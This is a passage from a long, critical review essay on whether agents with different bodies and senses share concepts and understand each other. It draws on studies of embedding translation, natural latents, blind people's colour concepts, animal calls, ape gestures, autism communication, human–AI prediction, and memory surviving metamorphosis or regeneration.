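In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of similarity is enough to translate between networks' text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of whole passages. Two networks each processed a million passages, with none in common, so the translating program had no matched pairs to learn from. It received only the resulting lists and couldn't query either network during the translation.

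The task resembles matching two railway maps that have no station names. If each map has a station with nine lines and a loop to its north, the two are probably the same station. The program learned to convert each network's lists into a common form and from there into the other network's form. Training penalised the program when a second program could tell converted lists from genuine ones, when a list converted to the other form and back didn't match the original, and when conversion changed the relations between passages.

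Jha and colleagues then converted a passage's list and checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidates in the other network came from the same passage. In 14 of the 20 pairings, the unconverted lists almost never gave the right match, but the converted lists did so 82% to 100% of the time. In the other six, the two networks had the same basic design and matched almost perfectly without conversion. A program trained on questions and Wikipedia answers did much worse on medical records, finding the right match only 1% of the time for one pairing.

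This result is striking if you think translation has to begin with two speakers looking at the same object. But people wrote all the passages in English, so both networks were modelling the same language and the same human interests. Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to networks with the same objective and the same kind of input. Their experiment didn't test whether the method would work between English and a record of what a bat hears.

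Showing that two networks' representations match also doesn't establish what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls this the disjunction problem and raises it as an objection to the Platonic hypothesis. Suppose a state in a network occurs whenever a goat appears, and also when a wolf appears at dusk. It might represent goats, with occasional mistakes, or it might correctly represent "goat or wolf at dusk". If a second network has a state that occurs on the same occasions, the two will score as perfectly alike either way. The proposed remedy is to look at how a system uses the state in its tasks. If the system runs from wolves in daylight but approaches one at dusk, and then learns to stay away, it had probably mistaken the wolf for a goat.

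### Natural latents

A different approach is to ask which concepts must be translatable, whatever the other mind is like. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, treat a concept as a latent variable, which is something an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. A latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once the variable is known, one part of the data gives no further information about another part.
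- **Redundancy:** each part alone is enough to work out the variable.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container comes close to meeting both conditions. A small sample from either end of the container gives nearly the same temperature. Once an observer knows the temperature, the exact movements of the molecules at one end reveal almost nothing about those at the other.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of some data, and each has a latent variable that accounts for everything connecting the parts. According to Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, Alice can be certain that her variable can be worked out from Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

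1. If Alice's variable is natural, either part of the data reveals it, so it is something the two parts have in common. Bob's variable accounts for everything they have in common, so it must contain hers.
2. If Bob were lazy, he could use the whole first part as his variable, since once he knows the first part it has nothing left to tell him about the second. He could equally use the second part. For Alice's variable to be recoverable from both of these choices, each part alone must reveal it, which is the redundancy condition.

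The theorem also holds approximately, as their example of a coin shows. The coin has an unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. Bob's variable is the exact bias. Given the bias, the first batch gives him no more information about the second, so his variable meets the mediation condition. Alice's variable is which side came up more often. Either batch will nearly always give her the same answer, so her variable comes close to meeting the redundancy condition.

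A thousand flips show the coin's bias to within about 0.03, so the two batches are likely to disagree only if the coin is nearly fair, with a bias between roughly 0.47 and 0.53. In those cases, which are 6% of the possibilities, Alice's answer is about as uncertain as the toss of a fair coin, which is one bit, so the average uncertainty should be about 0.06 bits. Wentworth and Lorell calculate 0.058. Their theorem allows for twice this error, so if Alice learned Bob's exact bias, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about her own variable would remain. She can therefore translate Bob's concept into hers even if he has never thought about majorities.

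The translation works only in that direction. If Alice knows only that heads came up more often, she can't tell whether the bias is 0.6 or 0.9. Her variable also fails the mediation condition, because someone who saw 900 heads in the first batch would expect more heads in the second than someone who saw 510. Translation is guaranteed to work in both directions only when both agents use natural variables, which then contain the same information.

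The theory's assumptions are the main difficulty for beings with unlike bodies. Alice and Bob have to divide the data into the same parts, but a bat and a person in the same garden receive different data. Alice and Bob also have to make the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post about an earlier version of the theory, treats approximate agreement as a possible weak point. Finally, Bob has to explain everything that connects the parts. Uexküll's tick doesn't need to work out that its signals all come from a mammal, so it may not have any variable from which to recover our concept of a mammal.

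Many sets of data have no natural latent, and where one exists, a translation that is possible in principle may be hard to find. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents still have to work out which words go with which variables. Concepts that apply to many things raise a further problem. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* opens with the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same as the redness of a car, when each could be a natural latent of its own object. People born blind can teach us something about this question.

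### Colour without sight

The philosopher John Locke thought, roughly, that people can get a concept such as colour only through the matching sense, in this case sight. If so, people blind from birth would have only a list of facts about colour. Marina Bedny, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, and her colleagues have tested this idea by comparing adults blind from birth with sighted adults.

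In a 2021 study, Judy Kim, Bedny and co-workers asked blind and sighted people for the usual colours of familiar things. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs are red. But when asked how likely two objects of the same kind were to have the same colour, both groups thought that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to match than two cars. The groups also made similar judgements about unfamiliar objects they could never have heard described, and gave similar explanations: a fruit's colour comes from the kind of thing it is, a sign's colour helps it serve its purpose, and a car's colour is up to the buyer.

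The blind participants had a working theory of colour and could apply it to new cases. They lacked some of the individual facts, which nobody can infer from a theory. Blind and sighted participants can therefore discuss why somebody would repaint a sign, and would probably understand each other on most practical matters that involve colour. These experiments don't address whether a blind person knows what red looks like, which is a version of Nagel's question about the bat.

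Blind people may have learned all this from conversation, but an earlier study suggests that they don't just repeat descriptions. In 2019 Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny asked blind and sighted people to sort animals by features such as shape, size, skin texture and colour. The two groups agreed least on colour, even though sighted people find it the easiest of these features to put into words. If blind people learned mainly from descriptions, the groups should have agreed most on colour. The blind participants seem to have inferred much of what they knew from the kind of animal, for example that an animal has feathers because it is a bird.

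Evidence also suggests that people can learn to connect touch and sight quickly. In the 17th century, William Molyneux asked whether someone born blind who gained sight could tell a cube from a sphere just by looking. Richard Held and colleagues tested five young people in India soon after surgery gave them sight. At first, they did little better than chance at picking out by sight an object they had just felt, but the few the researchers retested had improved greatly, one within days. Huh and colleagues cite this as what their hypothesis predicts, because a new sense that reveals the same shapes should be easy to connect to the old one.

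The studies show that people can share a concept even when one of them lacks a sense. But blind and sighted people still have the same kind of brain, share most of their senses, and talk to each other. The studies are much weaker evidence about a being that also lacks a human brain and doesn't talk with people.

### Words about bodies

Language models lack much more than sight. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared human ratings of 4,442 words, taken from two large surveys, with the answers that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini gave to the same questions. Some questions had little to do with the body, such as how pleasant or exciting the thing a word names is. Others asked how much people experience that thing through each sense, and how much they use a particular part of the body, such as the hand or the foot, when they deal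 with it.

The models were most like people on questions that had little to do with the body, less like them on the senses, and least like them on movement. GPT-4 and Gemini, whose training included images, came closer to people on questions related to vision. This fits the idea that images add information that text leaves out, but these models also differed from the older ones in size and training, which may explain part of the improvement. Models have changed a great deal since 2025, and many more of them now take in images, so the size of the gap then is a poor guide to its size today. The order of difficulty is more informative. Movement may come last because people rarely write down things like how they move their ankles on a staircase, which their readers already know from their own bodies.

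The result counts against the strong form of Lakoff and Johnson's claim that abstract concepts depend on bodily experience, because models without bodies could rate "justice" for pleasantness. But the models learned from the writing of people who have bodies. The study therefore shows that a system without a body can learn the pattern of these concepts from people, but leaves open whether a community without bodies would ever have developed them.

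### Adding a body

There is little evidence on whether giving artificial systems bodies makes their concepts more like ours. Huh and colleagues expected convergence to spread to robotics but had not yet seen it there, partly because slow, expensive hardware limits the data. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the question to world models, networks that predict how a scene will change after a given action, and calls this area largely unexplored. World models would be a useful case because two systems with different limbs could share a concept of a box but differ in what they represent as possible to do with it.

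*Discerning Quantity* (Donnelly and Keedwell, 2026) tested whether two programs, A-Learning and PPO, could learn a very simple concept, the difference between more and less. Many animals, including rats, crows and zebrafish, can tell a larger group of things from a smaller one. Earlier work in a text-based simulation had predicted that A-Learning would learn this too. Donnelly and Keedwell gave both programs virtual bodies in a three-dimensional arena with rewards in groups of different sizes. Neither program reliably chose the larger group, and both tended to stick with whatever first earned them a reward.

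The failure shows that a body and a reward are not enough to produce even this concept in every learner. It doesn't show that the programs couldn't form the concept. Even the versions of PPO that were trained beforehand had only 10,000 time steps, and a program that detects the larger group may still have trouble steering towards it, like the baby who reaches for a toy in the wrong place.

### How much of the likeness is inherited?

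Comparing language models with brains seems to avoid the problem that the models learn from people. In one common method, people read sentences in a scanner, and a language model processes the same sentences. Using some of the sentences, researchers fit a formula that predicts brain activity from the model's internal states, then test it on the rest. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains and models are both approaching one representation of reality, then larger models, models trained on more tasks and models that combine text with images should all resemble brains more closely.

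Such a finding would also fit a simpler explanation, since a model that is better at imitating human writing should be better at predicting brain activity in the people who write it. Studies of vision provide more independent evidence because a network can learn from photographs without any text. Networks trained on images develop detectors for edges at particular angles, and so do the brains of mammals. The networks didn't inherit these detectors from mammals, though engineers borrowed some of the networks' design from research on the visual cortex, and people chose what to photograph. This is among the best evidence that the structure of the world leads different systems to similar representations, but edge detectors are much simpler than concepts.

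Networks can also be similar because they share a design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models before and after training. Their average similarity on the CKA measure was 0.864 before training, when their settings were random, and 0.612 afterwards. The paper concludes that much of the similarity comes from the models' common design, and that training makes them less similar. Gröger and colleagues found that CKA, among other measures, gives inflated scores for unrelated networks, so some of the 0.864 may be an artefact. Either way, a high score between two trained models needn't mean that they have learned the same things about the world.

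The same paper suggests that language models represent their input in similar ways but reason about it differently. It compares them to mammals, whose early visual areas are alike while the areas that plan and control movement vary between species. The paper attributes the similarity in visual areas to the statistics of natural images. But mammals also inherited these areas from a common ancestor, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

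On current evidence, language models probably get most of their measured similarity to people from the human text they learned from. They match people best on what people write about and worst on what people do without comment. The similarity between vision and language models depends less on copying, but the photographs and captions both reflect what people thought worth noticing. After accounting for this human influence, the remaining similarity is mostly in low-level features, such as edges, and in broad categories.

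A cleaner test would use learners whose data people had not selected or described. One network could learn from an underwater microphone left running in a harbour, and another from a heat-sensing camera above the same water. The networks would get no captions, and their designs would differ as much as possible. Researchers would compare what the networks represent at the same moments to see whether both group the ferries together and separate them from the tugs.

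To interpret the score, the experimenters would need to compare it with scores from four other tests: the same networks before training, the same recordings with the times shuffled, a much larger set of moments, and two networks that both used microphones. They should also say in advance which concepts ought to match. A ferry's engine speed affects both its sound and its heat, so each recording might reveal it, and the theory of natural latents predicts that both networks could find it. The colour of the hull doesn't affect either very much. If the networks agreed about engine speed only after training, they could not have learned it from human writing, although the ferry itself would still be human-made.

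## How well do agents with different bodies understand each other?

Two agents can have similar concepts and still misread each other, as colleagues who share a language often do. Researchers measure understanding by presenting one agent's signals to the other and counting the mistakes, but studies differ in which mistakes they count. A listener may hear that a dog is frightened (its state) without realising that it wants to go outside (its intention). Two air traffic controllers may exchange information accurately for years without ever feeling at ease with each other. Success on one of these measures is weak evidence of success on the others.

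### Hearing how an animal feels

*Humans recognize emotional arousal in vocalizations across all classes of terrestrial vertebrates* (Filippi, Congdon and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people can tell how agitated an animal is from its calls. Twenty-five speakers each of English, German and Mandarin heard 90 pairs of calls from nine species. Each pair came from a single animal, with one call from a calmer moment and one from a more agitated moment. Listeners had to pick the more agitated call, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

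| Caller | Last common ancestor with humans (million years ago, roughly) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human (speaking Tamil) | – | 95% |
| Giant panda | 95 | 94% |
| Hourglass treefrog | 370 | 90% |
| African bush elephant | 105 | 88% |
| American alligator | 300 | 87% |
| Black-capped chickadee | 300 | 85% |
| Domestic pig | 95 | 68% |
| Common raven | 300 | 62% |
| Barbary macaque | 25 | 60% |

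The listeners did better than chance with every species, and the three language groups did about equally well. Across species, they did best when the agitated call was higher in pitch or had more of its energy at high frequencies. Filippi and colleagues explain this with Darwin's idea that excitement tightens an animal's muscles, including those that push air out when it calls, which changes the sound in similar ways in all air-breathing vertebrates. If so, the ability depends on common inheritance, and we can infer little from it about beings without that kind of voice.

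Close kinship doesn't explain the ranking, since people did much better with the frog than with the macaque. The table also doesn't show that frogs are easier to understand than monkeys, because the two calls in a pair differed more in some species than in others. The frogs were competing for mates at two levels of intensity, while the macaques were calling either soon after a disturbance or later.

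Greenall, Cornu and colleagues (2022) set a harder test in *Age, empathy, familiarity, domestication and call features enhance human perception* by comparing calls of the same type, such as two whinnies from one horse. They had checked the callers' arousal by heart rate or movement. In an online survey, 1,024 people from 48 countries heard calls from six kinds of hoofed animal and nonsense speech from actors. Listeners judged arousal correctly 54.1% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

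Participants in the survey also judged valence, meaning whether the caller's situation was pleasant or unpleasant. Their average accuracy was similar, at 55.3%, but accuracy varied widely between species. People did well with domestic horses. With Przewalski's horses, a wild relative with almost the same body, they tended to mistake the pleasant call for the unpleasant one. They made the same mistake with cattle, but less often. A keeper who trusted her ear with Przewalski's horses would do worse than one who knew she couldn't tell, because she would tend to comfort the contented horses and leave the unhappy ones alone.

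In *Humans recognize affective cues in primate vocalizations* (2023), Debracque, Slocombe and colleagues tried to find out whether people's understanding of other primates' calls depends on how closely related the species is to us or on how similar the calls sound to human voices. They played 68 people calls from humans, chimpanzees, bonobos and rhesus macaques, and asked whether each was a threat, a cry of distress or a friendly call. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. People recognised all three kinds of chimpanzee call and none of the macaque calls. They also recognised the bonobos' distress and friendly calls, but not their threats. Neither kinship nor similarity of sound explains this failure, because bonobos are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are, and their threats were not significantly further in sound from human voices than chimpanzee threats were.

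The result also depends on what researchers ask people to do. When the same people only had to say whether a call expressed, for example, distress or something else, they did better than chance on two of the three kinds of macaque call.

Rats make many of their calls too high for people to hear. In *Humans correctly assign emotional valence of rat vocalizations*, Maier, Ishiyama and colleagues (2026) lowered the pitch of such calls and found that people could then tell whether they expressed positive or negative emotion, though this depended on how far the pitch was lowered. Nobody grows up hearing these calls, so the listeners can't have learned them that way, but they may have learned the same cues from people or other animals.

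Nearly all of this research tests human listeners, but Filippi and colleagues cite experiments in which deer mothers responded to distress calls from the young of several other mammals, provided the pitch was in the range deer respond to. A deer that runs towards another species' infant has correctly detected distress but may be wrong about which animal is calling.

### What does the ape want?

Chimpanzees and bonobos make dozens of gestures to get others to do things. To find out what a gesture means, researchers note which response makes the ape stop gesturing. If an ape scratches itself loudly in front of a second ape until the second ape grooms it, the gesture probably means "groom me".

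Graham and Hobaiter (2023), in *Towards a great ape dictionary*, tested whether people can read these intentions. They analysed answers from 5,656 people who had never worked with primates. Each person watched 20 short videos covering ten common gestures and chose one of four meanings for each video, so guessing would score 25%. People got 52.1% right from the video alone, and 57.3% when they also read a line about what the apes had been doing. Someone who knew 36% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 52%.

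People completely failed to understand one gesture, shaking an object. Apes use it to invite sex, ask for grooming or make another ape move away, so a stranger can't tell much from the gesture alone.

Graham and Hobaiter leave open why people understand other apes' gestures so well. Humans may have inherited this understanding from an ancestor they share with the other apes. They may also work out the meanings, helped by similar bodies and social goals. Or the gestures may resemble the actions the ape wants, as when a chimpanzee pushes another in the direction it wants the other to go. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because our closest relatives are also the animals with bodies most like ours.

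### Sperm whales

Sperm whales exchange short patterns of clicks called codas. In 2024 Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues published an analysis of nearly 9,000 codas recorded off Dominica, which they sorted into 18 rhythms and five tempos. The whales also stretched or shortened their codas gradually, often in step with each other, and sometimes added an extra click. In 2025 Gašper Beguš and colleagues reported that the clicks also vary in their mix of frequencies, and compared this variation to human vowels.

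This is good evidence of structure, but neither study established what a coda means. Structure can exist without the kind of meaning that reports or requests have. Someone who had never heard music could study a thousand scores and learn that notes come in fixed lengths and that some combinations are common, but the notes wouldn't be about anything. Training a program to predict the next coda wouldn't be enough either, because it would learn only the pattern. Computers have matched the text embeddings of two networks without a dictionary, but both networks had learned from English, and nobody knows how much of what whales communicate has a counterpart in human speech.

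The best-supported meaning of sperm whale codas so far is clan identity. The whales live in clans with their own dialects, and some codas are so characteristic of one clan that they may mark membership in it.

To establish a more specific meaning for a signal, researchers have to record what usually happens around it, then play the signal when nothing else is happening and see what the listeners do. Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler did this in 1980 with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. When they played a recording of the leopard alarm with no leopard nearby, the monkeys still ran into the trees. The method is much harder to use with sperm whales because they spend most of their time hunting in deep water, where people can't easily see what they are responding to.

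People can get a whale to take turns calling with them without knowing what the calls mean. In 2021, Brenda McCowan and colleagues played a recorded contact call to a humpback whale named Twain in Alaska. Twain stayed near the boat for about 20 minutes and called back repeatedly, roughly following the timing of the playbacks, but the researchers didn't know what the call meant to her.

### Misunderstanding runs both ways

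In 2012 Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued that autistic and non-autistic people have difficulty understanding each other, and that psychologists blame only one side when they describe autistic people as poor at reading others, as they long have. He called this mutual difficulty the double empathy problem. For example, an autistic man might take a colleague's polite "We must have lunch sometime" as an invitation and get out his diary. If he then tells her that her report is badly organised, she might take it as an insult when he meant to help.

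The two people share a species, a language and much the same kind of body, so large differences in those can't be causing the trouble.

Studies of how people read each other's states and actions support Milton. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that non-autistic people have trouble identifying autistic people's facial expressions and mental states, and overestimate how self-centred autistic people are. Autistic people also move somewhat differently, and each group is better at predicting the actions of its own members. Even a small difference in how people use similar bodies may therefore make it harder for them to read each other.

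Crompton, Ropar and colleagues (2020), in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*, tested how well people pass on information, using a version of the game of telephone. A researcher told a story to one person, who retold it to a second, and so on down a chain of eight. Some chains were all autistic, some were all non-autistic, and the rest alternated between the two groups. Autistic chains kept about as many details as non-autistic ones, while mixed chains lost them faster, as Milton's idea predicts. The same team then set out to repeat the study on a larger scale.

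| | 2020 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| People | 72 | 311 |
| Chains of each type | 3 | 18 |
| Planned length of a chain | 8 people | 6 people |
| Material | A story | A story and a factual passage |
| Loss of detail in mixed chains | Faster than in the others | No faster |
| Rapport | Lowest in mixed chains | Highest in non-autistic chains |

The main result did not replicate in 2025, when mixed chains passed on the story and the factual passage as well as the other chains did. The evidence for no difference was moderate for the story and strong for the factual passage, where the data were about 125 times more likely under a model that ignored the type of chain. Autistic chains lost details of the story slightly faster than non-autistic ones, with about three more of the 30 details gone by the sixth person. Nobody had predicted this difference, it only just reached statistical significance,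 and the researchers didn't report it for the factual passage.

Crompton and colleagues suggest that the people in the second study varied more in age, gender and ethnicity, and that these differences may have hidden the effect of mixing autistic and non-autistic people. A simpler explanation is that the first study had too few chains. Each person can pass on only what has reached them, so one forgetful person near the start lowers the score of everyone who follows. With only three chains of each type, a couple of unlucky ones could have produced the original result. The 2020 analysis treated the 72 people as independent, while the 2025 analysis allowed each chain its own starting level and rate of loss.

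Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, used a task that needs fewer words. People showed each other how to twist a puzzle of 24 wedges into the shape of a dog, and mixed chains again did as well as the others. The sample was probably the same as in the story study, because the numbers and ages of the participants are almost identical.

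Rapport, which participants rated out of 500, followed a different pattern from information. Storytellers in non-autistic chains rated it about 36 points higher than those in mixed chains and 33 points higher than those in autistic chains. Among listeners the gaps were about 22 and 21 points, though the second was not quite significant. Autistic and mixed chains therefore differed by only two or three points, and the clearest finding is that non-autistic people felt most at ease with each other. Crompton and colleagues write in their discussion that autistic people particularly enjoyed talking to other autistic people, but these ratings hardly support that.

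Telling people whether the others in their chain were autistic raised rapport by nearly 20 points, though the effect was significant only for listeners. It made little difference to how much information they passed on.

The failed replication doesn't refute Milton, because retelling a story is largely one-way and has a right answer, whereas his examples concern how people interpret each other's behaviour. Two people can pass on every detail of a story while each thinks the other is being rude. But the result removes what had been the most direct evidence that autistic and non-autistic people lose information when they talk to each other.

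### People and machines

A language model learns about people from text in which huge numbers of them describe what they felt and what they did next. Its users have mainly their own conversations with it to learn from, and may have to start again when the company replaces it.

People tend to predict what a model can do as though it were a person. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples in 2024 of how people generalise from a model's answer to one question to its likely performance on another. We can usually assume that a person who solves a hard equation can also add up a bill, but a model that solves the equation may get the bill wrong. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the tasks people chose to give them, because people trusted the more capable models with tasks they did badly.

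Users also have trouble telling how sure a model is. In a 2025 study, Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers to exam questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. The model's internal probabilities were a better guide, but its usual wording didn't convey them. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect them, people judged the answers more accurately.

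Language models have done well on some tests of understanding people. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. They reported in 2025 that it predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' models did in nearly every experiment. That year Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models five tests of emotional intelligence. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in earlier studies. But these tests describe a situation in words and offer a choice of answers. A model that does well on them shows that it can interpret a description of an upset person, which is easier than noticing that someone is upset when nobody has said so.

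These studies used models that are now outdated, so the exact scores matter less than the difference in what each side had available to learn from.

Robot designers can reduce the imbalance by making their machines easier to read. In 2013 Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa pointed out that the movement people expect isn't always the one that reveals its purpose soonest. If two cups stand side by side, a robot arm that reaches straight for the right-hand one leaves an observer unsure until late in the movement. An arm that first swings out to the right takes a longer path but shows much earlier which cup it is reaching for.

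In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) expects that people will never be able to fully predict a generally intelligent machine, because it would keep learning in a complicated world and nobody could foresee every situation it would meet or how it would respond. This claim rests on argument rather than measurement. The same argument applies equally to people and dogs, whom we predict well enough to live with. Minai accepts this and suggests expecting no more of such machines than of well-behaved people and trained animals.

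In 2024 Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that messages written by an AI system made people feel more heard than messages written by other people, but that people felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI. In the autism study, by contrast, knowing about the other person's difference raised rapport. This may be because learning that someone is autistic helps to explain their manner, while learning that a message came from a machine makes people doubt whether anyone cared.

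### Ancestry, body and practice

Common ancestry sometimes helps people understand another animal's calls, but it doesn't reliably predict whether they will. People recognise chimpanzee threats but miss bonobo threats, and they can hear agitation in a frog's calls. All these animals use breath to produce their calls, as we do. Because this similarity between our bodies and theirs is also inherited from a common ancestor, these studies can't separate the effect of physical similarity from that of ancestry. To do that, researchers would need an animal that produces sound in a similar way but evolved the ability independently, or a machine that expressed its condition through an artificial voice.

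Language models can predict people without having a similar body, at least in tasks that researchers can put into words. But they rely on an enormous record of human behaviour, so their success doesn't show that a being without such a record could do the same.

The evidence on whether practice helps is mixed. Greenall and colleagues cite earlier studies in which familiarity helped people judge the calls of cats, pigs, chimpanzees and tree shrews. In their own survey, how often people met a species made no difference, but people who worked with animals did slightly better. One explanation is that practice helps mainly when people find out whether they were right. A farmer who goes to see why a cow is calling learns what the call meant, unlike someone who just walks past the field every day. Centaur also had feedback, since its training compared each prediction with the person's actual choice.

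Shared activity gives both sides this kind of feedback. A honey-hunter soon knows whether he has followed the bird correctly, and the bird learns which sounds lead to wax. Participants in the recognition studies get no such feedback, because they only hear a recording and choose an answer. Someone living with a Przewalski's horse could offer it hay, see it turn away and realise they had misunderstood its call.

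## What stays the same when an agent's body is changed?

Studies of how people interpret other animals can't separate the effect of a similar body from the effect of common ancestry. Some experiments avoid this problem by keeping the same agent, or at least the same nervous system, and changing the body. If the agent can still do something afterwards, that ability didn't depend on the part that changed. However, some of the best-known results are weaker evidence than their reputation suggests.

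### Eyes on the tail

In 2013 Douglas Blackiston and Michael Levin reported that tadpoles could learn to use an eye outside the head. They grafted eye-forming tissue from one frog embryo onto the trunk or tail of another, then removed the second animal's own eyes. The experiment involved 134 tadpoles, according to Live Science's *Whoa! Mutant Tadpoles Sprout Eyeballs on Their Tails*.

The training resembled a 2010 procedure described in *A Second-Generation Device for Automated Training and Quantitative Behavior Analyses*. Red light covers half of a dish and blue light the other half, and a tadpole gets a mild electric shock whenever it is in the red half. The pattern turns by 90 degrees every ten minutes, so no spot is always safe. A camera records whether the tadpole learns to stay in the blue light. In the 2010 version, the red half was also dimmer, so a tadpole could have succeeded by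 detecting differences in brightness rather than color.

*Eye eye what have we here* (Easter, 2013) reports that the grafted eyes worked in 19% of cases. Those eyes had sent nerves to the spinal cord instead of directly to the brain. Eyeless tadpoles given the same training didn't learn. This control is essential because *Albino Xenopus laevis tadpoles prefer dark environments compared to wild type* cites evidence that tadpoles respond to changes in the colour of light even without eyes. A reaction to the light alone would not have shown that the tail eye was working.

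Most of the animals did poorly on the learning tests, and BioTechniques' *Heads or tails* reports that most of the transplanted eyes never connected with the host's nerves. In a 2017 follow-up, *Serotonergic stimulation induces nerve growth and promotes visual learning*, some tadpoles received a drug that acts on serotonin receptors and promotes nerve growth. The treated tadpoles that learned received half as many shocks in the last session as in the first, while the number stayed constant for those that didn't learn. That contrast adds little, since an animal that learns to avoid shocks will get fewer of them.

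Nobody knows how the brain uses visual signals that arrive through the spinal cord. The signals may carry some marker of where they came from, but Tufts University's *Ectopic Eyes Function Without Connection to Brain* (2013) calls this a hypothesis that still needs testing. The animal received the graft as an embryo, so the experiment shows that a nervous system can develop with an unusual body and learn through it. It doesn't show whether one can adjust to a new body later in life.

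### What a moth remembers

A moth can remember something it learned as a caterpillar, before its body changed. In *Retention of Memory through Metamorphosis*, Blackiston, Casey and Weiss (2008) trained tobacco hornworm caterpillars to avoid the smell of ethyl acetate, a solvent, by following the smell with an electric shock eight times. Each caterpillar then chose between scented and plain air in the two arms of a Y-shaped chamber. Of 41 trained caterpillars, 78% chose the plain air. About a month later, after metamorphosis, 77% of the 27 moths they tested did the same. Insects that had experienced only the smell, only the shock, or neither chose at random at both ages.

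Traces of the chemical on the pupa, rather than memory, might have made the adult moths avoid the smell. To check, Blackiston and colleagues washed the pupae of trained caterpillars, and the moths still avoided the smell. They also put scented gel on the pupae of untrained caterpillars, and those moths didn't avoid the smell.

They also report that 80% of the trained insects that chose plain air as caterpillars chose it again as moths, and conclude that individuals kept their preferences. But they compared this figure with 50%. Since 77% of all the trained moths chose plain air, we would expect about 77% even if each moth's choice had nothing to do with its own earlier one. The group kept the aversion, but the 80% figure is little evidence that individuals kept their own preferences.

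Caterpillars that learned at an earlier stage still avoided the smell two moults later, but not as moths. Blackiston and colleagues suggest that the early memory depended on brain connections that metamorphosis breaks, while the later memory used connections that develop later and survive. This fits what biologists knew about fruit fly brains. However, only 15 of the moths had been trained at the earlier stage. Even if 77% of such moths avoided the smell, a test on 15 would fail to detect the aversion nearly half the time.

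Fruit flies now look like a counterexample to the idea that memories survive metamorphosis. In *No evidence for aversive associative olfactory memory through metamorphosis in Drosophila*, Poppinga, Mika and colleagues (2026) trained fly larvae to avoid a smell by pairing it with shocks or strong salt. The larvae remembered for at least five hours, but the adult flies showed no sign of the memory, even when they had been genetically altered to keep many of their larval neural connections. An earlier study found that flies do remember, but it tested them slightly sooner after they emerged, so a memory might have faded in the extra days. Poppinga and colleagues leave open whether other insects keep such memories. Whether a memory survives may depend on which parts of the brain a species rebuilds.

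Even the moths could have used only part of what they knew as caterpillars. *Self-Improvising Memory* points out that a caterpillar has a soft body and crawls over leaves, while the adult has a hard body, flies and drinks nectar, so commands to the caterpillar's muscles are useless to the adult. The moths remembered that a smell was bad, but had to use different legs to act on that memory.

### Flatworms that regrow their heads

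Planarian flatworms can regrow a whole brain. In the 1950s and 1960s, James McConnell and others paired light with electric shocks until worms contracted at the light alone. They reported that worms regrown from the tails of trained worms still remembered the training. Other laboratories got mixed results, and most researchers stopped studying the subject.

Shomrat and Levin (2013), in *An Automated Training Paradigm Reveals Long-term Memory in Planaria*, kept some planarian worms for ten days in dishes with a rough floor and others in smooth dishes, and fed both groups liver. Later they put each worm alone in a rough dish with a smear of liver in a brightly lit quarter. Worms avoid light and explore an unfamiliar place before eating, so Shomrat and Levin measured how soon each worm spent three minutes in a row in the lit quarter. Worms used to the rough floor did so sooner, even two weeks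 after training, which is long enough for a worm to grow a new head.

Shomrat and Levin then cut off the heads of trained and untrained worms, removing the entire brain, and waited for the tails to grow new heads. The worms from trained tails were slightly quicker to eat, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In a second experiment, they fed both groups once in the rough dish and tested them four days later. This time the trained group was significantly quicker (P = 0.027). The test counted only differences in the predicted direction, and a test that counted both directions would give about 0.054, just above the usual limit of 0.05. A second measure, the number of worms that settled within eight minutes, gave a somewhat clearer result.

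On this evidence, training a worm before decapitation may help it relearn once its head regrows. *Bioelectric networks* (Levin, 2023) says without qualification that the regrown worms show recall, which is a stronger claim than the data support. According to an account of the work on the Node, a website for developmental biologists, the training could be improved to produce a stronger memory.

The older evidence has since become weaker. Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026), in *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, cite a review that counted 36 successful attempts at light–shock training and seven published failures. Working with two species, they repeated one of the most careful early protocols as closely as they could, then tried a recent one and several variations. None of the worms learned. Scorers watching the recordings also often disagreed about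 whether a worm had contracted. Two scorers agreed on 92% of the trials, mainly because the worms usually did nothing, but of the trials where at least one of them saw a contraction, both saw one in only 22%.

Kelso and colleagues didn't test the rough-floor method or the species that Shomrat and Levin used, so their failure doesn't refute the 2013 result. But it casts doubt on the earlier reports of memory without a head, because the worms in those studies may never have learned anything to remember.

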